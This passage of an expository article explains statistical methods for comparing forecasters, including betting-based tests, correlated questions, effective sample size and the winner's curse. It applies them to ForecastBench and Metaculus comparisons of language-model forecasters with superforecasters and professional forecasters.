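$$\bar d_t \pm \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{(t+\rho)\,\ln\frac{t+\rho}{0.05^2\,\rho}}$$

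where $\rho$ is a constant chosen in advance. After 1,000 forecasts, the best choice of $\rho$ gives a margin of about 0.096, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary interval when the differentials have the widest possible spread. Their recommended version estimates the spread from the data and is usually much narrower. They applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found that probabilities derived from Las Vegas betting odds were better on average than those of the website FiveThirtyEight, with the interval excluding zero from about the 10,000th game.

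The interval covers the average lead in the conditions that occurred. For the two economists who always forecast 2% and 4% inflation, respectively, it can show which one did better in a given decade without assuming anything about how inflation moves, but not which would do better in the next decade.

The guarantee also requires bounded losses, because a gambler can't size a bet safely without knowing the worst possible outcome. The Brier score is bounded, but the logarithmic score and the squared error for inflation or share prices are not. For the logarithmic score, Choe and Ramdas offer a truncated version, which no longer always rewards honest forecasts, and a rescaled version for yes-or-no events. They also describe an approximate interval for unbounded losses, whose guarantee holds only in long records.

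#### Horizons longer than one step

With a horizon of three months, a bet placed in January pays out in April, so the gambler places February's and March's bets without knowing January's result. Multiplying all the bets together would no longer be valid. Henzi and Ziegel divide the forecasts into three streams (January, April, July and so on, then February, May, August, then March, June, September), multiply within each stream and average the three results:

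$$e_T = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\ \prod_{t\,=\,k,\;k+h,\;k+2h,\dots} E_t$$

Averaging the streams keeps the expected value at or below 1 but wastes evidence. With 120 monthly forecasts and a twelve-month horizon, each of the twelve streams has at most ten bets. If every stream grows from 1 to 5, the average is still 5.

Ville's theorem applies to each stream but not to their average. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) describe two remedies in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. The evaluator can average the highest capital each stream has reached and raise the threshold by a factor of $e\ln h$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For $h = 12$ months the factor is 6.75, so the average must reach 135 instead of 20. Alternatively, the evaluator can reduce the current capital to allow for the bets still open, which can be very conservative.

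Grob and colleagues used such tests to check whether probability forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland were well calibrated. Simple "no change" and autoregressive models generally passed. More complex models that combine many economic series were overconfident and failed in turbulent periods. For the United States one such period was the financial crisis, and for the euro area it was the jump in inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed these failures, because errors in opposite directions can cancel over a long record.

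#### The loss of power

The betting test has less power because it makes fewer assumptions. Henzi and Ziegel simulated a series whose dependence lasts four steps and two ideal forecasters, one of whom always has one more step of recent data. The Diebold–Mariano test, which was valid in this stationary setting, detected the better forecaster more often than the betting test did. The gap was larger at horizons of two and three steps than at one, because the betting test averages over streams at the longer horizons.

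They also compared statistical methods for turning computer weather forecasts into probabilities of rain at four European airports, using about five years of test data. One method was tailored to rainfall, one was a general-purpose method, and one was a simplified version of the tailored method. Four of the comparisons were:

| Better method on average | Airport and horizon | Average Brier scores | Gambler's final capital | Diebold–Mariano p-value |
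|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, over general | Brussels, 5 days | 0.161 and 0.171 | 17.0 | 0.0002 |
| Tailored, over general | Zurich, 5 days | 0.156 and 0.165 | 15.2 | below 0.0001 |
| Tailored, over general | Zurich, 4 days | 0.132 and 0.138 | 4.1 | 0.003 |
| General, over simplified | Brussels, 3 days | 0.134 and 0.136 | above 100 | 0.19 |

In the first three rows, the Diebold–Mariano test gives very strong evidence, but the gambler's capital stays below 20, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. In the last row, the betting test gives much stronger evidence because the two tests have different hypotheses. The capital of more than 100 is strong evidence that the general method was better than the simplified one on some days, while the p-value of 0.19 is only weak evidence that it was better on average.

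## Correlated questions in forecasting tournaments and language-model benchmarks

Most tests that allow for dependence put forecasts in time order and assume that the dependence weakens as the forecasts get further apart. In a forecasting tournament, forecasters give probabilities for many separate questions, often on the same day, so the forecasts have no such order, and one event may make all the questions correlated.

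Some of the dependence comes from scoring the same question repeatedly. A forecaster who gives a new probability every day on a question that stays open for 90 days gets 90 Brier scores from one outcome. Someone who stays at 80% scores 0.04 ninety times if the event happens and 0.64 ninety times if it doesn't. Averaging each question's daily scores into one score removes this kind of dependence.

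Tournament organisers also generate many questions from similar data. They may ask whether each of several hundred companies' share prices will be higher in a month, and a single market-wide fall will settle most of the answers. One event can also settle most of the answers to questions that people write by hand. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before 2025. Whether the virus spread or stayed contained would decide most of the answers.

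### A ceiling on the effective number

Suppose the loss differentials between two forecasters on $n$ questions each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The $n(n-1)$ covariances between different questions are then all $\rho\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\left[n + n(n-1)\rho\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

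As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ rises toward a limit of $1/\rho$, because each new question is correlated with all the earlier ones. With $\rho = 0.05$, the first 20 questions count as about 10 independent ones, 500 count as about 19, and the limit is 20. In a stationary time series, the correlations die out as the forecasts get further apart, so doubling the length of the record roughly doubles the effective number.

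Survey statisticians call the divisor $1+(n-1)\rho$ the design effect. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, estimated it for professional matches of the video game Counter-Strike, where a team that wins a round can afford better weapons in the next. The variance of the number of rounds that the favourite won in a 15-round half was about twice what it would have been if the rounds were independent. That implies $\rho \approx 0.074$, so the 15 rounds are equivalent to about 7.35 independent ones.

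Parshakov could measure this because the data cover tens of thousands of contests. The organiser of one tournament can't, because a shock that moves all the loss differentials together barely affects their spread. Within a single tournament, the expected sample variance is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.05$, this is only 5% below $\sigma^2$, while the true variance of the average is 26 times the textbook value.

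### How large a lead is convincing

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a rule for judging a lead when questions are independent. If two forecasters give an event probabilities $q$ and $q'$, and $X$ is the outcome (1 or 0), the difference between their squared errors is $(q-q')(q+q'-2X)$. Only $X$ is random, so if the event's true probability is $p$, the difference has variance $4p(1-p)(q-q')^2$, which is at most $(q-q')^2$. The average difference over $n$ questions has a standard error of at most $\delta/\sqrt{n}$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasters' probabilities. If $\delta$ is 0.1 over 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01 and a lead of 0.02 is convincing. MacKay won a 64-match World Cup contest in 2010 by 0.002 and concluded that luck had probably decided it.

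With correlated questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $n$:

| Questions | Lead needed if independent | Effective number at $\rho = 0.05$ | Lead needed at $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 16.8 | 0.049 |
| 500 | 0.009 | 19.3 | 0.046 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 19.9 | 0.045 |

Strong forecasters' Brier scores often differ by 0.02 or less, so a lead that would look decisive if 500 questions were independent could easily be due to chance when the questions are correlated.

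Correlated outcomes don't always produce correlated loss differentials. The formula multiplies $X$ by $-2(q-q')$, so when two outcomes are positively correlated, their loss differentials are positively correlated if the same forecaster gave the higher probability on both questions, and negatively correlated if each forecaster gave the higher probability on one. In the mpox example, the correlation matters greatly if one forecaster expects the virus to spread and the other doesn't. If they agree about the spread but disagree haphazardly about particular countries, most of the correlations cancel. The value of $\rho$ therefore depends on the pair of forecasters as well as the set of questions.

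### The winner's curse

Ranking many entrants also favors the lucky ones. If 20 forecasters are equally good and their chance errors are independent and normal, the top scorer's expected lead over the average is about 1.9 standard errors. With the standard errors above, that lead is 0.008 on 500 questions if they are independent and 0.043 if $\rho = 0.05$. The lead is due entirely to chance, so its expected value in the next tournament is zero. Statisticians call this overestimate of the winner's skill the winner's curse.

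When one event affects many questions, it also changes which forecasts win. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that forecasts the politics and economics of 2025 from September 2024, when nobody knows who will win the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each event's probability under either winner and averages the two, while a gambler assumes one candidate will win and forecasts accordingly.

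They reduce this to a model with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether every question has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of "yes". Before the hidden coin is known, each question has a 50% chance, so the honest forecast is 50%. One gambler always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and its expected values per question are:

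| Forecaster | Hidden coin favours "yes" | Hidden coin favours "no" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the lowest loss on average but usually comes second, whichever way the hidden coin falls. The honest forecaster wins only if the share of "yes" outcomes is between about 41.5% and 58.5%. Adding questions makes this less likely: the chance is about 18% with 20 questions and 4% with 100. Any two outcomes in this model have a correlation of 1/9, so a list of any length counts as no more than nine independent questions.

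Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. MacKay notes that players who are behind near the end of a tournament tend to make extreme forecasts, and recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and avoiding winner-takes-all prizes. Whether language models gamble like this is unclear, because their forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent. Even without gambling, if many models with different leanings enter a benchmark, the one whose leaning happened to match events will probably come top.

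### ForecastBench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it to use only questions about the future, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. An automated system released 1,000 questions every two weeks. "Market" questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and "dataset" questions came from templates applied to data series such as share prices and temperatures.

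Slides from ForecastBench (2025) put the number of forecasts for one set of 1,000 questions at about 11,250, of which 10,000 concerned data series. Each dataset question had eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. Half of the 1,000 questions were pairs of other questions, for which models had to forecast all four combinations of answers. The horizons are nested, so if a series moves like a random walk, its changes over the next 180 and 365 days have a correlation of 0.70. The human comparison used 200 questions without pairs, but the slides list 422 dataset scores, so some questions must have been scored at more than one horizon.

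ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the original bank. Paleka and colleagues criticised this concentration and the narrow question templates. A typical ACLED question asks whether a country will have more riots in a given 30 days than its recent monthly average, so one wave of unrest can settle the questions on riots, protests and violence in that country. ACLED had less weight in the rankings than its half share of the bank suggests, because each question set drew equally from the sources. The narrow templates are still a problem, because questions from one source can share a cause even when the sources have equal weight.

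#### How the scores work now

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, described a redesign in October 2025. Each round now has 250 market and 250 dataset questions, and the two types carry equal weight. Because forecasters answer different questions, the ranking subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so the adjusted market score is a loss differential against the market.

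The published number is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100\%$$

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. A reader pointed out that the square root could undermine the incentive to report honest probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published an addendum explaining why this problem doesn't affect the ranking.

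New models wait 50 days before joining ForecastBench's main leaderboard, but a preliminary one ranks them once 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. All 225 outcomes come from one short period. If the loss differentials on any two questions had a correlation of 0.05, the 225 questions would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, three of the four had dropped below them as more questions resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the drop is consistent with leads based on few effectively independent questions.

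#### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided bootstrap p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from Google DeepMind and xAI. High p-values don't establish equality, because a small effective number of questions can also produce them. The institute acknowledged that many confidence intervals overlap substantially, that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

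In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts were a snapshot from people who worked largely alone and did little updating. It also asked whether the top systems were forecasting or copying market prices, which forecasters on the main leaderboard can see. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would answer the objection about the human forecasts but not the question about copying.

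*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters against the market by resampling their questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system ($p = 0.004$) and the superforecasters ($p = 0.017$) were significantly better. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it ranked first on the same leaderboard, largely on the same outcomes.

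The superforecasters' result is fragile too. It is based on 57 resolved market questions that 39 people forecast on one day in July 2024. Their average loss was 0.0173 below the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval comes from resampling single questions, which treats them as independent. By the equal-correlation formula, an average correlation of about 0.004 between the 57 loss differentials would make the interval include zero. The questions cover varied topics, so the true correlation may be that small, but 57 questions from a single date are not enough to confirm it.

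Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%. Index values can therefore be compared only between forecasters on the same date.

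### How Metaculus weights questions

Metaculus runs regular contests between forecasting bots and a team of professional forecasters, on live questions whose answers nobody knows. It gives an independent question a weight of 1 and reduces the weights of related ones. A repeated question has a weight of 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on. Each question in a group of $N$ logically related questions, such as whether GDP growth will exceed 2%, 3% or 4%, has a weight of

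$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}$$

Three related questions weigh 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Six count as 2.4, and 64 count as about six. The staff use their judgement to weight questions that are merely similar. In the first contest, in the third quarter of 2024, about 60% of the questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

Metaculus then runs a t-test on the weighted scores, dividing their weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight. This gives the right standard error if the groups are independent and each group's total weight equals its effective number of independent questions. Under the equal-correlation formula, the weights imply a correlation of 0.89 for a pair of related questions, 0.5 for a group of three, 0.30 for a group of six and about 0.16 for a group of 64. There is no obvious reason why larger groups should be less correlated, and a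 group's total weight keeps growing with its size instead of levelling off at $1/\rho$, as it would under a fixed correlation $\rho$.

The weights changed the rankings considerably. One of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts on geomagnetic storms counted as 1.5 questions instead of three. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, despite having forecast more than 100 questions. Metaculus took such swings as a sign of how noisy the rankings are.

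To avoid the winner's curse, Metaculus picks its team of top bots using questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compares the bot team's median forecasts with the professionals' on questions both answered. This guards against luck on individual questions. But both sets of questions come from the same few months, so a bot that guessed right about an event affecting both sets could benefit on both.

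Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* give the scores of the bot team against the professionals, on a logarithmic scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative values favour the professionals:

| Season | Average score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
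| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |

For spring 2026, Metaculus gives the one-sided p-value, 0.247. The interval for that quarter is much narrower than the others, probably because the bots' and professionals' probabilities had moved closer together. Such convergence reduces the variance of the loss differential, as in MacKay's formula. The professionals' lead in four consecutive quarters is better evidence than any one of the p-values, because each quarter had new questions and new forecast dates.

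The weighting widens the intervals only a little. In the fourth quarter of 2024 the professionals answered 122 questions, and Metaculus based its comparison on a total weight of 96. That makes the standard error at most 13% larger than if the questions were treated as independent, which is equivalent to assuming an average correlation of no more than 0.002 between them. If one shared event had raised the average correlation to 0.02, the 122 questions would have counted as only 36 independent ones, and the standard error would have been 85% larger. Metaculus acknowledges that its method doesn't capture the full covariance between questions.

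### Clusters and separate periods

Clustering by event needs no weights or estimate of $\rho$. The evaluator groups all questions that depend on the same event and resamples whole groups, much as the block bootstrap resamples whole stretches of dates. If 500 questions form 100 independent groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 167 independent questions. The ranking code of another forecasting benchmark, AI Prophet's *bootstrap*, can resample whole events, but by default it resamples single markets, several of which may belong to the same event.

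Grouping questions requires deciding which ones belong together. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wanted independent outcomes and criticised benchmarks that rely on recurring data sources for producing highly correlated questions. Their system wrote 1,499 varied questions and removed duplicates, and a language model rated only 2% of sampled pairs within the same topic as quite similar. But questions that differ in wording and subject can still have a common cause. The set includes 121 questions on Gaza war diplomacy, covering hostage releases, aid deliveries and recognition of a Palestinian state, and one agreement could influence them all. If their loss differentials had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 121 questions would count as about five independent ones. All 1,499 questions also concern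 the same eleven weeks, and grouping by topic does not account for an event that affects every topic.

Only separate test periods can deal with such an event. If 500 questions are split evenly between ten independent periods, and $\rho = 0.05$ applies only within a period, they count as 145 independent questions, compared with 19 when they all come from one period. Paleka and colleagues stress that both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must differ. If a forecaster answers questions about 2025 and 2026 in September 2024, for example, both sets depend on the 2024 election. ForecastBench has a new forecast date every two weeks, but one-year questions from neighbouring rounds share 351 of their 365 days, so those rounds are far from independent.

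Separate periods also make gambling less likely to succeed. In the coin model, a gambler who bets on a new hidden coin in each period has to be right about three-quarters of the time to beat the honest forecaster overall. If each period has many questions, the gambler's chance of doing so is 50% over one period and about 5% over ten. But if 20 gamblers guess independently, the chance that at least one beats the honest forecaster over the ten periods is still about two in three, so the winner's curse needs its own correction.

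The main drawback is time, because ten separate quarters take two and a half years, by which point developers will have replaced the models under test. Evaluators can cover more periods at once by asking a model about past dates, but they must use events from after its training data ends. Paleka and colleagues point out that the period available for such tests is shrinking as developers train on more recent data, and that stated cutoff dates are unreliable. Search engines restricted to earlier dates also let in later information. For example, a search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.
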